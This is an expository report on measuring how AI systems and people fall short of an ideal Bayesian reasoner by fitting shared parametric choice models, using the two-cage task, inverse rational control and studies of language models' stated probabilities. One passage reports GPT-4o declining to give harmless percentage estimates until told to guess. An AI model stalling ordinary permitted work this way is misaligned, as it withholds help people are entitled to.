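# Comparing AI systems with ideal reasoners by fitting a shared model and reading its parameters

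## What the method compares: answers, parameters and an ideal reasoner

Researchers can compare an AI system with an ideal reasoner to study how the system arrives at its answers when they can observe only the answers. They pick a task for which probability theory supplies the best possible response, record the system's answers on many versions of the task, and fit a mathematical model to those answers. The model has a few adjustable numbers, called parameters, which describe habits such as how strongly the system reacts to new data. One setting of the parameters describes the ideal reasoner, which makes the best possible use of the information in the task, given a stated goal. The fitted parameters are the values that best account for the system's answers, and the researchers measure how far these are from the ideal setting. Researchers can apply the same procedure to people, which places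 people, AI systems and the ideal reasoner on one scale.

The more common way to evaluate an AI system is to count its right answers. Two systems can score alike while following different rules, and a rule that works under the tested conditions may give wrong results in others. This failure is called misgeneralization. *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (Guiomar, Torre and colleagues, 2026) likewise says that similar performance, and even similar behavior, may not be enough to conclude that a language model relies on the same computations as a person.

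### Two cages and six draws

A small example illustrates most of the ideas. The economists Mahmoud El-Gamal and David Grether used it in experiments with students in the 1990s, and Mu, Rawat and colleagues later gave the same problem to several versions of ChatGPT in *Who is More Bayesian* (2025).

Two bingo cages hold balls. In the first cage, 2/3 of the balls are marked, and in the second, 1/2 are. The experimenter rolls a die and uses the first cage if it shows 1 or 2, so the first cage has a 1/3 chance of being used. The experimenter then draws six balls from the selected cage, which the subject cannot see, putting each ball back before the next draw. Four of the six are marked. The subject knows all of these numbers and has to say which cage the balls came from.

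Bayes' rule gives the probability of a claim after new data arrive. It is simplest in terms of odds, the probability of a claim divided by the probability of its negation:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds before the draws, here 1/3 divided by 2/3, or 0.5. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the draws if they came from the first cage, divided by their probability if they came from the second. A marked ball is 4/3 times as probable from the first cage as from the second, and an unmarked ball is 2/3 as probable, so four marked and two unmarked balls give a ratio of (4/3)⁴ × (2/3)² ≈ 1.40. The posterior odds are therefore about 0.70, so the probability of the first cage is about 0.41. An ideal reasoner who wants to name the right cage as often as possible picks the second, even though the draws on their own favor the first.

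Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition:

log posterior odds = log prior odds + log likelihood ratio

In the example, −0.69 + 0.34 = −0.35. The advantage of this form is that each term can take a coefficient:

log odds of the agent's belief = a × log prior odds + b × log likelihood ratio

Here a is the prior coefficient and b the evidence coefficient. Both equal 1 for an ideal reasoner. An agent with a below b gives the draws too much weight relative to the starting odds, which psychologists call the representativeness heuristic or base-rate neglect. The opposite imbalance has the name conservatism. (The full model of Mu and colleagues has five parameters, and a later section builds it up.)

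Now take two agents with opposite defects. One ignores the starting odds entirely (a = 0, b = 1). The other ignores the draws (a = 1, b = 0) and always names the cage that was more probable to begin with, guessing when the two were equal. Binomial arithmetic gives the rate at which each of them names the right cage over many trials:

| Agent | First cage has prior 1/3 | Prior 1/2 | Prior 2/3 |
|---|---|---|---|
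| Ideal reasoner | 71.1% | 66.8% | 71.4% |
| Ignores the starting odds | 66.4% | 66.8% | 67.2% |
| Ignores the draws | 66.7% | 50.0% | 66.7% |

A tester who used only a prior of 1/3 would see almost no difference between the two agents, even though at a prior of 1/2 one is ideal and the other does no better than chance.

Mu and colleagues prefer decision efficiency to accuracy because a mistake on an easy trial lowers expected success more than a mistake on a near tie, and accuracy counts both equally. Decision efficiency is an agent's expected success rate divided by the ideal reasoner's, while accuracy is the share of choices that agree with Bayes' rule. At a prior of 1/3, the agent that ignores the draws agrees with the ideal reasoner on 81% of trials and the agent that ignores the starting odds on 73%, yet their efficiencies are about 94% and 93%. The second agent errs more often, but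 only on trials with exactly four marked balls, which are near ties. Efficiency reflects the effect of these errors better than accuracy does, but it still cannot distinguish the two agents, whose coefficients are as far apart as they could be.

### From belief to choice

The coefficients describe a belief, and the experimenter sees only a choice. A model therefore needs a second part, a choice rule, to connect them. People and language models do not always give the same response to the same problem, so the rule has to produce probabilities. The usual one is the softmax or logit rule, which Guiomar and colleagues trace to work by Duncan Luce (1959) and Daniel McFadden (1974):

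probability of option i = exp(vᵢ / s) / [exp(v₁ / s) + exp(v₂ / s) + …]

Each v is the value that the agent attaches to an option, and s is the decision noise. (Many papers use the inverse of s, under the name inverse temperature.) In the cage task the value of naming a cage is the agent's probability that the cage is correct. If p stands for that probability for the first cage, the formula reduces to:

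probability of naming the first cage = 1 / (1 + exp((1 − 2p) / s))

With the ideal belief of 0.41 and s = 0.05, an agent names the first cage about 3% of the time. At s = 0.2, it does so 29% of the time. As s grows, this rate approaches 50%, which is guessing. As s shrinks toward zero, the agent comes closer to always picking the cage it considers more probable.

Under this rule, errors also become rarer as the belief becomes firmer, which matters for fitting. In El-Gamal and Grether's earlier model, an agent guesses on a constant share of trials, however strong the evidence, and otherwise follows a fixed cutoff on the number of marked balls. Mu and colleagues object that nobody should guess as often when the evidence is overwhelming as when it is balanced. This seems right for people and is at least a reasonable starting assumption for language models.

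### Finding the parameters

Fitting runs this machinery backwards. The choices are known and the parameters are not, so the researcher looks for the parameter values under which the recorded choices would have been most probable. This is maximum likelihood estimation. If θ stands for all the parameters together, and the trials are independent, the likelihood is the product of the probabilities that the model assigns to each choice the agent in fact made:

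L(θ) = P(choice 1 | θ) × P(choice 2 | θ) × … × P(choice n | θ)

Computers work with the logarithm of this product, which is a sum and has its peak at the same θ.

Suppose an agent faces the trial above ten times and names the second cage eight times. Suppose also, for now, that its belief is the ideal 0.41, so only the noise, s, is unknown. With s = 0.05, the model makes the two choices of the first cage very improbable, and the log likelihood is −7.3. Pure guessing does slightly better, at −6.9. The log likelihood is highest, at −5.0, when s is about 0.13. The model then predicts the first cage 20% of the time, which matches the observed rate. In *Structural Behavioral Economics*, a guide to fitting models of this kind, DellaVigna (2018) counts it as an advantage of maximum likelihood that it uses all the variation in the data. The main alternative matches the model to a few summary figures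 that the researcher selects.

That conclusion depends heavily on the assumption about the belief. An agent with a prior coefficient of 2 would hold a belief of 0.26, and with noise of about 0.35 it would also name the first cage 20% of the time. Ten repetitions of one trial cannot distinguish these agents, but trials with other priors and other draws can, at least in principle. Whether a realistic experiment includes enough such trials is the problem of weak identification, discussed in its own section below.

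### Origins in vision science, psychology and economics

The ideal reasoner entered experimental science through the study of eyesight. Photons arrive at random moments, so even a perfect detector will sometimes miss a faint spot against a bright background. In the 1940s Hessel de Vries and Albert Rose calculated that, for such a detector, the brightness of the faintest detectable spot grows with the square root of the background's brightness. Human eyes follow this law only over a limited range. Geisler (1989), in *Sequential Ideal-Observer Analysis of Visual Discriminations*, thought that this poor fit was one reason vision scientists had neglected the approach, and that it was a bad reason because the ideal observer is a model of the physical limits on performance, not of the human observer. In his account, the gap between human and ideal performance measures the information that later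 stages of the visual system lose. If the two rise and fall together as the stimulus changes, the stimulus explains the change without any further explanation involving the brain.

Geisler also noted a limit of the method. The ideal depends on the prior probabilities of the possible stimuli, which an experimenter controls in a laboratory but which may be impossible to measure outside it. The ideal also depends on the goal, since Kersten and Mamassian (2009) point out in *Ideal Observer Theory* that what counts as "best" depends on stated gains and losses.

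In psychology, John Anderson made a bolder use of optimality around 1990, which he called rational analysis. *The Place of Cognitive Architectures in a Rational Analysis* adopts the working hypothesis that the mind always optimizes the organism's adaptation. The theorist specifies the goals of the cognitive system, models the environment to which it has adapted, makes as few assumptions about computational limits as possible, and derives the optimal behavior. The theorist then compares this behavior with published experiments and revises the assumptions if the two don't match. Anderson's main example was memory, which he treated as a library that must predict which item will be needed next. He made this prediction using Bayes' rule in odds form, with one factor for the item's past use and another for the present cues. He used a model of library borrowing to represent the environment and derived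 the familiar curves of practice and forgetting.

Critics replied that a theorist can choose whichever environment fits the data, and the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science acknowledges that most such models lack hard evidence about the environments people live in. Memory is a partial exception, because words recur in *New York Times* headlines with roughly the statistics that Anderson's model requires. The critics' objection largely doesn't apply to the cage task, because the experimenter sets the environment and tells the subject what it is.

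The requirement that parameters stay the same when conditions change comes from economics. In *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), Robert Lucas criticized the large statistical models that governments used to compare policies, which contained a stable trade-off between inflation and unemployment. He described a simple economy in which sellers cannot tell a general rise in prices from a rise in the price of their own goods, so they produce more whenever prices rise unexpectedly. As long as inflation is steady on average, data from this economy will show a reliable link between inflation and output. But if a government relies on that link and permanently raises inflation, it gains no output, because sellers come to expect the higher rate. The estimated parameters described how sellers behaved under one policy, and they changed when the policy changed.

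Structural estimation is in large part a response to this problem. The researcher writes down a model of how agents form beliefs and make choices, then estimates parameters that are meant to stay fixed when the setting changes. DellaVigna describes comparison across settings as a test of the model, because the "deep" parameters of a well-specified model should come out similar. In El-Gamal and Grether's model of the cage task, the cutoff changes with the number of draws even for an ideal reasoner. With a prior of 1/3 and six draws, an ideal reasoner names the first cage only if more than four balls are marked. With twelve draws, the cutoff is eight. Mu and colleagues gave up the cutoff model partly because its cutoffs depend on the experiment's design in this way. The ideal coefficients on the prior and the evidence are 1 in both cases. Calling the estimation structural does not guarantee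 that a particular language model's coefficients will also stay the same across settings, so this has to be tested.

### A yardstick or a theory of the mind

Geisler's ideal observer and Anderson's rational mind can have identical equations but be used to make different claims. Geisler measures human performance against the ideal, so a large gap between them is a useful result, whereas Anderson treats the ideal as a hypothesis about the mind, so a large gap is evidence against his theory. In *Bayesian models of cognition revisited*, Tauber, Navarro and colleagues (2017) argue for a third use, which is to describe how people reason without claiming that they reason optimally, and to use data to determine the model's assumptions.

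The method in this report fits a descriptive model whose possible settings include the ideal reasoner, which serves as the yardstick. Finding that an AI system is far from the ideal therefore does not refute anything, and finding that it is close does not show that it carries out Bayes' rule internally. Mu and colleagues note that a decision rule may have no connection to any well-defined belief, and that some machine-learning classifiers make nearly optimal choices without having beliefs at all. A fitted "belief" is a quantity in the model that accounts for the system's choices. Showing that something inside the system corresponds to it requires other evidence.

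### Why one model has to serve every agent

People and language models need to be fitted with the same model, even if separate models would fit each group better, because a parameter has a meaning only within its own model. In a later model by El-Gamal and Grether, the weighted sum of prior and evidence directly determines the probability of a choice, with no separate step for the belief. The two coefficients therefore also reflect the noise, and an agent approaches the ideal reasoner only as both grow without bound. In that model, an agent with both coefficients equal to 1 would name the wrong cage on about 36% of trials like the one above, whereas in the model of Mu and colleagues the same values, with no bias or noise, describe a perfect reasoner.

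The difficulty remains even when two models fit equally well. DellaVigna and three colleagues studied how unemployed Hungarians searched for work and fitted two models of impatience to the same data. In the first, people discount the future at a constant rate, and the estimates implied that a benefit one year away is worth 5% of its present value. In the second, people put extra weight on the present and otherwise discount at an ordinary rate, and the estimate of that extra weight was in line with other studies. The two models fit about equally well. If one group of job-seekers had been fitted with the first model and another group with the second, the first group would have looked far more impatient only because of the choice of model.

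Guiomar and colleagues fitted the same model to every agent in their study, both people and language models. The drawback is that one model has to suit very different kinds of agent. If it suits people but not a language model, fitting it to the language model still produces a value for each parameter, but that value may not mean what it means for a person.

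## Choosing a task and deciding what counts as ideal

A shared model needs a setting that represents the ideal reasoner. Researchers can define that setting only if they can work out the best response to the task, and for most tasks they can't. Mu and colleagues contrast the cage problem with medical diagnosis, where researchers compare language models with doctors by having expert panels score their answers. Most cases have no objective measure of the correct diagnosis, so when a language model disagrees with the panel, either could be wrong.

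### What makes a task usable

The researcher has to know the process that generates the data. In the cage task, a die roll determines the cage and the balls are drawn at random, which fixes every probability in Bayes' rule. Psychologists had often instead asked subjects to read a description of a person and judge whether the person was more likely to be an engineer or a lawyer. Grether objected in 1978 that verbal descriptions make it hard to control the information subjects receive. Two readers can draw different conclusions from the same sentence about someone's hobbies, and nobody knows the correct likelihood ratio.

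The task also needs a goal. In one of the cage experiments, some subjects received $10 if they named the right cage on a randomly selected trial, which gave them a reason to be right as often as possible. They learned their results only at the end, apparently so they would not change their methods along the way. A researcher cannot pay a language model, so the prompt has to state the goal.

Finally, the trials must vary enough to separate the parameters. If both cages are equally probable at the start of every trial, the log prior odds are always zero. The prior coefficient then multiplies zero, and no amount of data can reveal it. A less obvious failure occurs if the draws always favor the same cage as the die, in a fixed proportion. Suppose the log likelihood ratio is always k times the log prior odds. The agent's log odds are then

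(a + k × b) × log prior odds

and the data reveal only the sum a + kb. A good design therefore includes trials on which the prior and the draws conflict. It also includes near ties, because agents with quite different coefficients will all name the same cage when the ideal posterior is 0.99.

These requirements exclude most of what people use AI systems for. Mu and colleagues quote Hutchinson and Meyer, who observed in 1994 that optimal solutions are known for relatively few problems, all of them well specified, while humans evolved to deal with ill-specified ones. Results from tasks that meet the requirements are at best indirect evidence about the excluded uses.

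### Computing the best response

For the cage task the best response has a closed form, meaning that a single formula gives it. An ideal reasoner names the first cage when the posterior log odds are above zero. With a prior of 1/3 and n draws, m of them marked, the condition is

log(1/2) + m × log(4/3) + (n − m) × log(2/3) > 0

which simplifies to m > 1 + 0.585n and yields the cutoffs given earlier for six and twelve draws.

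The calculation is this short because the subject makes only one choice, and that choice does not affect the draws. If an agent's actions affect what it sees, the value of an action depends on what the agent will do later, so the researcher needs dynamic programming, which starts from the last decision and works backwards.

Suppose the prior for the first cage is again 1/3, the prize for naming the right cage is $10, and the agent may buy up to three draws, one at a time, for 5 cents each. Without any draws, it should name the second cage, which is right 2/3 of the time. One marked ball would raise the probability of the first cage to only 0.40, two to 0.47, and three to 0.54, so the agent would change its choice only if all three balls were marked. An agent that looked one draw ahead would conclude that a draw is worthless and buy none.

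Dynamic programming gives a different answer. Let V(p, n) be the expected payoff, as a share of the prize, when the first cage has probability p and n draws are still available:

V(p, n) = max { p, 1 − p, −c + q × V(p₊, n − 1) + (1 − q) × V(p₋, n − 1) }

Here c is the cost of a draw as a share of the prize, q is the probability that the next ball is marked, and p₊ and p₋ are the beliefs after a marked and an unmarked ball. With no draws left, V is the larger of p and 1 − p. The researcher computes these final values first, then the values with one draw left, and so on. The best policy is to buy a draw and keep buying as long as every ball is marked. This raises the chance of winning from 66.7% to 68.2%, which is worth about 15 cents, and the draws cost about 9 cents on average. Guiomar and colleagues used the same method to confirm the best way to search for evidence in their task, although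 that task's final choice has a closed form.

### Four standards

Exact calculation still leaves open which problem the ideal agent is supposed to be solving. At least four standards are in use:

| Standard | The ideal agent responds best to | What a gap means |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | The process that really generates the data | Lost success, from any cause |
| Consistent | The probabilities that the agent itself states | The agent's stated numbers do not fit together |
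| Rational but possibly mistaken | The process as the agent assumes it to be | No assumptions of the permitted kind make the behavior optimal |
| Resource-rational | The real process, with a charge for computation | The agent could do better for the same effort |

The coefficients of 1 in the cage task describe a correct agent. An agent can be consistent and still be badly wrong. For example, if it starts out 90% sure of the first cage for no reason and then applies Bayes' rule perfectly, its probabilities will be consistent, but it will often name the wrong cage.

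### A forager with the wrong rates

The simulated agent in *Inverse Rational Control* (Wu, Schrater and Pitkow, 2018) shows how behavior can be rational without being correct. It looks for food in two boxes, where food appears and disappears at random. A color on each box gives an unreliable hint about whether there is food inside. The agent presses a button to open a box and take any food. Food adds 1 to the agent's reward, each press subtracts 0.3, and each move between the boxes subtracts 0.4.

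In the first box, food appears with probability 0.15 per time step when there is none, and disappears with probability 0.05 when there is some. The agent assumes 0.20 and 0.10. If γ is the rate of appearance and ε the rate of disappearance, the probability that food is present t steps after the agent empties the box is, ignoring the colors,

γ / (γ + ε) × [1 − (1 − γ − ε)ᵗ]

After three steps the true probability is 37% and the agent's estimate is 44%; after ten steps they are 67% and 65%. The agent is too optimistic about a box it has just emptied and slightly too pessimistic about one it has left alone for a while. It falls short of the correct standard, since an agent with the true rates would earn more reward. But given the rates it assumes, its choices maximize its expected reward, apart from a little decision noise. Kwon, Schrater and colleagues (2020), in *Inverse Rational Control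 with Partially Observable Continuous Nonlinear Dynamics*, call such behavior "rational but not optimal".

Inverse rational control infers from an agent's behavior the assumptions that would make that behavior rational. The experimenter knows the parameters of the real world but has to infer those of the agent's internal model. To do this, the researcher computes the best policy for many possible internal models and looks for the model under which the agent's recorded actions are most probable. Solving the planning problem from scratch for each candidate would be slow, so Kwon and colleagues trained one neural network to act well across the range of internal models. They also averaged over what the agent might have seen, since an experimenter cannot observe the noise in an animal's senses. The method recovered the internal models of simulated agents.

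Something similar happens in real animals. Golub, Yu and Chase (2015), in *Internal models for interpreting neural population activity during sensorimotor control*, studied monkeys that controlled a device through their recorded brain activity. Mismatches between the monkeys' internal models of the device and the actual device explained roughly 65% of their movement errors. Most of the errors therefore seem to reflect control that was reasonable given the monkeys' internal models, though they would look like poor control if judged only by how the device actually worked.

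The method infers the agent's costs and rewards together with its assumptions, so an error in one estimate can offset an error in another. Wu and colleagues overestimated their simulated forager's optimism about food, but they also overestimated its cost of pressing the button, which offset the first error. A second simulated agent with the estimated parameters behaved much like the original. Stating the payoffs in advance reduces this ambiguity but does not remove it. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) studies the general problem formally.

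### Comparing stated answers with stated inputs

Researchers can also ask agents for their probabilities instead of inferring them. In *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy*, Vitali and Banaji (2026) gave GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet a problem that Cao, Kleiman-Weiner and Banaji had given to people in 2019. A man and a woman work at the same hospital, and one is a doctor and the other a nurse. The agent states the probability that the man is the doctor. It then learns that the man (in other sessions, the woman) recently performed surgery, and states the probability again. It also estimates what percentage of doctors and of nurses of that person's gender perform surgery. Applying Bayes' rule to the first probability and these percentages gives the posterior that the agent should have stated, given its own estimates.

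The hospital study covers 294 people and 420 sessions with each language model. A second study, with 348 people and 840 sessions per language model, replaced the doctor and nurse with a pilot and a flight attendant, and surgery with talking to air traffic control. The table shows the average stated posterior minus the average implied one, in percentage points:

| Agent | Surgery, man | Surgery, woman | Air traffic control, man | Air traffic control, woman |
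|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | −2 | +6 | −4 | +5 |
| GPT-4o | −4 | −5 | −2 | −8 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | −2 | −1 | −1 | −3 |

People's errors narrowed the gap between their estimates for the man and the woman. In the second study, their own inputs implied a 94% chance that the man was the pilot after he had talked to air traffic control and a 63% chance for the woman, but they stated 90% and 68%. In the hospital study, the error for the man was not statistically significant, and the error for the woman was significant on only one of two tests. Both language models stated lower probabilities than their own inputs implied in every condition.

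The direction of the language models' errors is less informative than it seems. Claude put the share of nurses who perform surgery at exactly 0% in all 420 sessions, and GPT-4o did so in 99.3% of its sessions, compared with about a third of people. If nurses never operate, whoever operated is certainly the doctor, so the implied posterior is 100% and any error must be downward. Vitali and Banaji interpret the zeros as a sign that the language models apply a fixed rule where people make graded estimates. Even so, slight rounding would matter. If Claude's 0% stood for 0.5%, its average inputs would imply a posterior of about 96% for a woman who had operated, and its average answer of 99% would be too high instead of too low. GPT-4o's shortfall for the man would mostly remain.

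The order of the questions also affected the answers. Claude stated a posterior of 100% in all 210 sessions where it had to give the percentages first, but its median posterior was 95% when it gave them last. When the percentages come last, the consistent standard compares Claude's posterior with numbers it had not yet given, so a mismatch doesn't mean that Claude failed to use numbers already in the conversation. GPT-4o moved the opposite way in the hospital study, averaging 94% when the percentages came first and 97% when they came last.

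The "hypocrisy" in the title refers to a different finding. After the pilot problem, the agents read about a Person X, who thought that a man who had performed surgery was more likely to be a doctor than a woman who had done the same. They rated this judgment from 1 to 7 for fairness, justness, accuracy and intelligence. The median ratings were 3 to 4 from people, 2 from GPT-4o and 1 from Claude. Vitali and Banaji see a contradiction, since the same agents had just relied on gender in their own estimates. This is plausible for people but doubtful for the language models. If 0% of nurses perform surgery, a man and a woman who have both performed it are both certainly doctors, and Person X is wrong. The language models' usual figures for nurses therefore imply that they should disagree with Person X, though the harshness of their ratings may need explaining.

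### Charging for computation

An agent that spends an hour on a 10-cent decision may be correct, but few people would call it ideal. Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths developed resource-rational analysis, in which the ideal agent makes the best use of limited computation. *Rational metareasoning and the plasticity of cognitive control* describes the underlying problem as choosing the computations that earn the highest total reward when computation is limited.

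For example, suppose that in the cage task from the previous section the three priors are equally common and the prize is $10. The ideal reasoner is right 69.8% of the time and the agent that ignores the starting odds is right 66.8% of the time, a difference worth about 30 cents per trial. If these are the only two methods available, and the agent would pay more than 30 cents per trial to avoid the effort of combining the odds with the draws, then ignoring the odds is resource-rational.

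It is hard to determine how much an agent's effort counts against its rewards, because researchers rarely observe effort and often estimate it from the same choices they want to explain. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes models of this kind, in which the agent first decides how much to find out, with a penalty for gathering information, and then acts. The researcher estimates both the agent's rewards and the penalty from its choices. If the penalty can take any value in any condition, it can explain almost any shortfall. The researcher can test the idea by holding the penalty fixed and changing the prize, because an agent that skips a calculation to save effort should stop skipping it when enough money is at stake. With language models, a researcher can also limit the computation directly. For example, Guiomar and colleagues restricted some of their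 models to a response of a single token, the unit in which these systems read and write text.

### Ideals chosen after the fact

Estimated costs are one case of a wider problem. Very different agents can look ideal under suitable assumptions, including both defective agents from the cage task. The agent that ignores the starting odds is a perfect Bayesian if it assumes that both cages were equally likely to be used, whatever the die showed. The agent that ignores the draws is also a perfect Bayesian if it assumes that the cages contain the same share of marked balls.

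In *Bayesian Just-So Stories in Psychology and Neuroscience* (2012), Bowers and Davis argued that psychologists often choose assumptions in this way. One of their examples concerns why objects tend to look slower when contrast is low, as in fog. Weiss, Simoncelli and Adelson explained this in 2002 as optimal inference by a viewer who expects most things to move slowly and relies more on that expectation when the evidence is poor. They acknowledged that they had no direct evidence for the expectation. Other researchers then found that fast objects can look faster at low contrast, and Stocker and Simoncelli pointed out that the theory could fit this too if the prior rose at high speeds.

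A second example concerns what a person is trying to achieve. Soccer goalkeepers stop the most penalties when they wait to see where the ball is going, but they nearly always jump early. Bar-Eli, Azar and Lurie suggested that jumping early is optimal for a goalkeeper who also feels worse about conceding a goal after standing still than after jumping. Bowers and Davis find this reasonable, but object that if goalkeepers had waited, researchers could have called that optimal too, by assuming that goalkeepers care only about stopping penalties.

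In *How the Bayesians Got Their Beliefs (and What Those Beliefs Actually Are)* (2012), Griffiths, Chater and colleagues replied that it is only meaningful to call behavior optimal relative to a specified problem, which includes the agent's assumptions. They also argued that data can refute a Bayesian model with particular assumptions but not the Bayesian framework as a whole, and they say the same of evolution by natural selection. In their view, a framework survives if it keeps producing useful models. They said that researchers rarely set out to show that people are optimal, and agreed that anyone who does so needs strong constraints on the assumptions. Griffiths and Tenenbaum had met this requirement in 2006 by collecting data on how the quantities in their prediction task were distributed in the real world and using those distributions as the priors.

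The cage task illustrates the difference between a model and a framework. Whatever prior and shares of marked balls an agent assumes, each additional marked ball in a sample of fixed size changes its log odds by the same amount. The agent can therefore switch cages at most once as the number of marked balls rises. An agent that reliably named the first cage after three and after five marked balls, but the second cage after four, would be irrational under every such assumption. Only a new kind of assumption, such as a dislike of the number four, could make its answers rational.

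Bowers and Davis (2012), in *Is That What Bayesians Believe?*, answered that many researchers do claim optimality, sometimes in the titles of their articles. They also argued, following Matt Jones and Bradley Love (2011), that different priors and likelihoods would probably fit the data just as well. If so, a good fit is weak evidence for the model's particular assumptions. This objection holds even if Griffiths and colleagues are right about everything else, but measuring the priors independently, as Griffiths and Tenenbaum did, is a good answer to it.

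### What fixing the ideal in advance does

Fixing the prior, likelihoods and goal before any agent responds, as in the cage task, addresses Bowers and Davis's main complaint.

It does not show why an agent falls short. A subject who ignores the starting odds may weigh them badly, or may not believe that the experimenter followed the die. It also does not guarantee that the agent adopts the stated goal. Someone paid for right answers may still want to look decisive, like the goalkeeper, and a language model may not treat the question as a request for a probability. When Vitali and Banaji began a session by asking GPT-4o what percentage of nurses perform surgery, it refused to give figures until they told it not to worry about sources and to make its best guess.

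Publishing the analysis plan beforehand has limits too. Vitali and Banaji published theirs, but the zeros made some of the planned tests impossible, and they had to replace others. They had fixed the rule for computing the ideal, but the agents supplied the inputs, and nearly all of the inputs from the language models produced an ideal at the top of the scale.

Even when the ideal is fixed in advance, the descriptive model can still be too flexible, because the ideal determines what values the parameters should have but not which parameters the model should include. A researcher who adds a new bias parameter for every odd result can fit almost any behavior, as easily as one who keeps adjusting the priors.

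## Building one model for people, AI systems and the ideal, and fitting it

Mu and colleagues use only five parameters in their model of the cage task, which they call the structural logit model. The parameters are the evidence coefficient, the prior coefficient, a bias, the typical size of the agent's calculation errors, and the decision noise.

### The five parameters

The first part of the model describes the agent's belief:

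log odds of the agent's belief = bias + b × log likelihood ratio + a × log prior odds + e

As before, b is the evidence coefficient and a is the prior coefficient. A positive bias favors the first cage on every trial, regardless of the die and the draws. The last term, e, is the calculation error, which takes a new random value on each trial from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation h. A slip in multiplying fractions is part of e because it could push the belief either way, while a habit that pushes the belief the same way every time would show up in the bias or the coefficients.

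The second part is the choice rule from the first section. Since e is random, the model averages over its possible values:

probability of naming the first cage = average over e of 1 / (1 + exp((1 − 2p) / s))

The symbols p and s mean the same as before. The formula sets the prize for a right answer to 1. Doubling both the prize and the noise would leave every choice probability unchanged, so we can only estimate the noise relative to the prize from the data.

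The ideal reasoner has a bias of 0, coefficients of 1 and 1, and no noise of either kind. An agent with the same bias and coefficients but some noise is a "noisy Bayesian". An agent shows base-rate neglect if a is below b and conservatism if a is above b, whatever the size of the coefficients. An agent with a = 2 and b = 3 therefore counts as neglecting the starting odds, even though it reacts to them twice as strongly as it should. Because both coefficients are above 1, it is also overconfident, meaning that its beliefs are usually too close to 0 or 1.

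The choice rule also sets a minimum error rate. An agent that is certain which cage is correct still names the other one with probability 1 / (1 + exp(1/s)), which is about 7% when s is 0.38 and 21% when s is 0.75.

Calculation error and decision noise have similar effects on choices, and it is hard to estimate both from choices alone. When subjects only name a cage, Mu and colleagues therefore set h to zero and estimate s. When subjects state a probability, they set s to zero and estimate h.

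### One set of parameters for 221 students

The largest set of human data comes from El-Gamal and Grether's experiments at four Californian universities. The experiments used the cages from the running example, with six draws per trial and priors of 1/3, 1/2 and 2/3. Mu and colleagues had usable records for 221 students. They first treated the students as copies of one agent and fitted a single set of parameters by maximum likelihood. The best fit had a bias of 0.05, an evidence coefficient of 2.38, a prior coefficient of 1.86 and decision noise of 0.38.

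On the trial with a prior of 1/3 and four marked balls out of six, these values give

log odds = 0.05 + 2.38 × 0.34 + 1.86 × (−0.69) ≈ −0.43

which is a belief of about 0.39 in the first cage. The choice rule then has this average student naming the first cage about 36% of the time. The ideal reasoner never names it on this trial.

The belief is close to the ideal 0.41 even though the coefficients are far from 1, because the extra weight on the draws nearly cancels the extra weight on the starting odds. Most of the errors on this trial therefore come from the noise. With the ideal belief and the same noise, the figure would be 39%. The extra weights don't cancel on other trials. For example, with a prior of 1/2 and five marked balls, the ideal belief is 0.74 and the average student's is 0.92.

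Mu and colleagues used the Akaike information criterion to compare this model with others. It equals twice the number of parameters minus twice the log likelihood. Lower values are better, so the criterion penalizes extra parameters.

| Model | Parameters | Log likelihood | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| El-Gamal and Grether's cutoffs | 4 | −1952 | 3912 |
| Logit on the prior and the number of marked balls | 3 | −1821 | 3648 |
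| Noisy Bayesian | 1 | −1801 | 3604 |
| Structural logit | 4 | −1773 | 3554 |
| Small neural network | 5 | −1772 | 3554 |

The noisy Bayesian model fits well for a model with one adjustable number, but it fits clearly worse than the structural logit model. We can therefore reject the idea that all the students had ideal beliefs and differed from the ideal only through noise.

El-Gamal and Grether had concluded from the same experiments that, if all students follow one rule, Bayes' rule describes them best. This can be reconciled with the imbalance between the pooled coefficients, because an agent with those coefficients and no noise would make the same choice as the ideal reasoner for every possible draw at all three priors. A model based on cutoffs, which must be whole numbers of balls, therefore cannot detect the imbalance, but the structural logit model can because it also uses how the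 error rate varies with the strength of the evidence.

The students who could win $10 had an average decision efficiency of 93.5%, against 92.3% for the unpaid students, a difference that was not statistically significant. This is weak evidence against the idea that the students skipped the calculation to save effort, because $10 on one trial out of many is a small reward for getting any particular trial right.

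### Why the average student is misleading

Pooling assumes that the 221 students share one set of habits. Mu and colleagues dropped this assumption by fitting a mixture model, in which each student belongs to one of a few types and each type has its own parameters. Nobody knows in advance who belongs to which type, so the likelihood of one student's choices is a weighted average:

L(student) = λ₁ × L(choices | type 1) + λ₂ × L(choices | type 2) + …

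Each λ is the share of students who belong to that type. The fitting procedure estimates the shares along with the parameters, and the researcher adds types until another one no longer improves the fit enough to justify its parameters. Three types raised the log likelihood from −1773 to −1655, a much larger gain than the structural logit model had made over the noisy Bayesian one. The rows on the running trial follow from the estimates:

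| | Ideal | Pooled fit | Base-rate neglect | Less noisy | Very noisy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of students | – | 100% | 51% | 29% | 20% |
| Bias | 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 | −0.05 | −0.07 |
| Evidence coefficient | 1 | 2.38 | 3.43 | 1.18 | 0.99 |
| Prior coefficient | 1 | 1.86 | 1.58 | 1.59 | 1.43 |
| Decision noise | 0 | 0.38 | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.75 |
| Belief in the first cage, running trial | 0.41 | 0.39 | 0.53 | 0.32 | 0.33 |
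| Names the first cage, running trial | 0% | 36% | 55% | 10% | 39% |
| Decision efficiency | 100% | – | 94.7% | 98% | 81.6% |

None of the three groups resembles the pooled fit, so a researcher who compared a language model with the pooled values would not be comparing it with a typical member of any group. About half of the students name the wrong cage more often than not on the running trial, and more than a quarter rarely do.

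The researcher can also use the fitted shares as priors in Bayes' rule to estimate how likely each student is to belong to each group. Suppose a student names the first cage on the running trial. The base-rate neglect group does this 55% of the time and the less noisy group 10%, so the probability that the student belongs to the base-rate neglect group rises from 51% to 73%. Each further choice updates it again. El-Gamal and Grether's own method, the estimation-classification algorithm, instead assigns each student to the single most probable type. Mu and colleagues got similar results with it.

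The very noisy group has by far the lowest efficiency, even though its coefficients are not statistically distinguishable from the ideal ones. Nearly Bayesian beliefs are of limited use to these students because they choose the wrong cage a fifth of the time even when they are sure of the right one.

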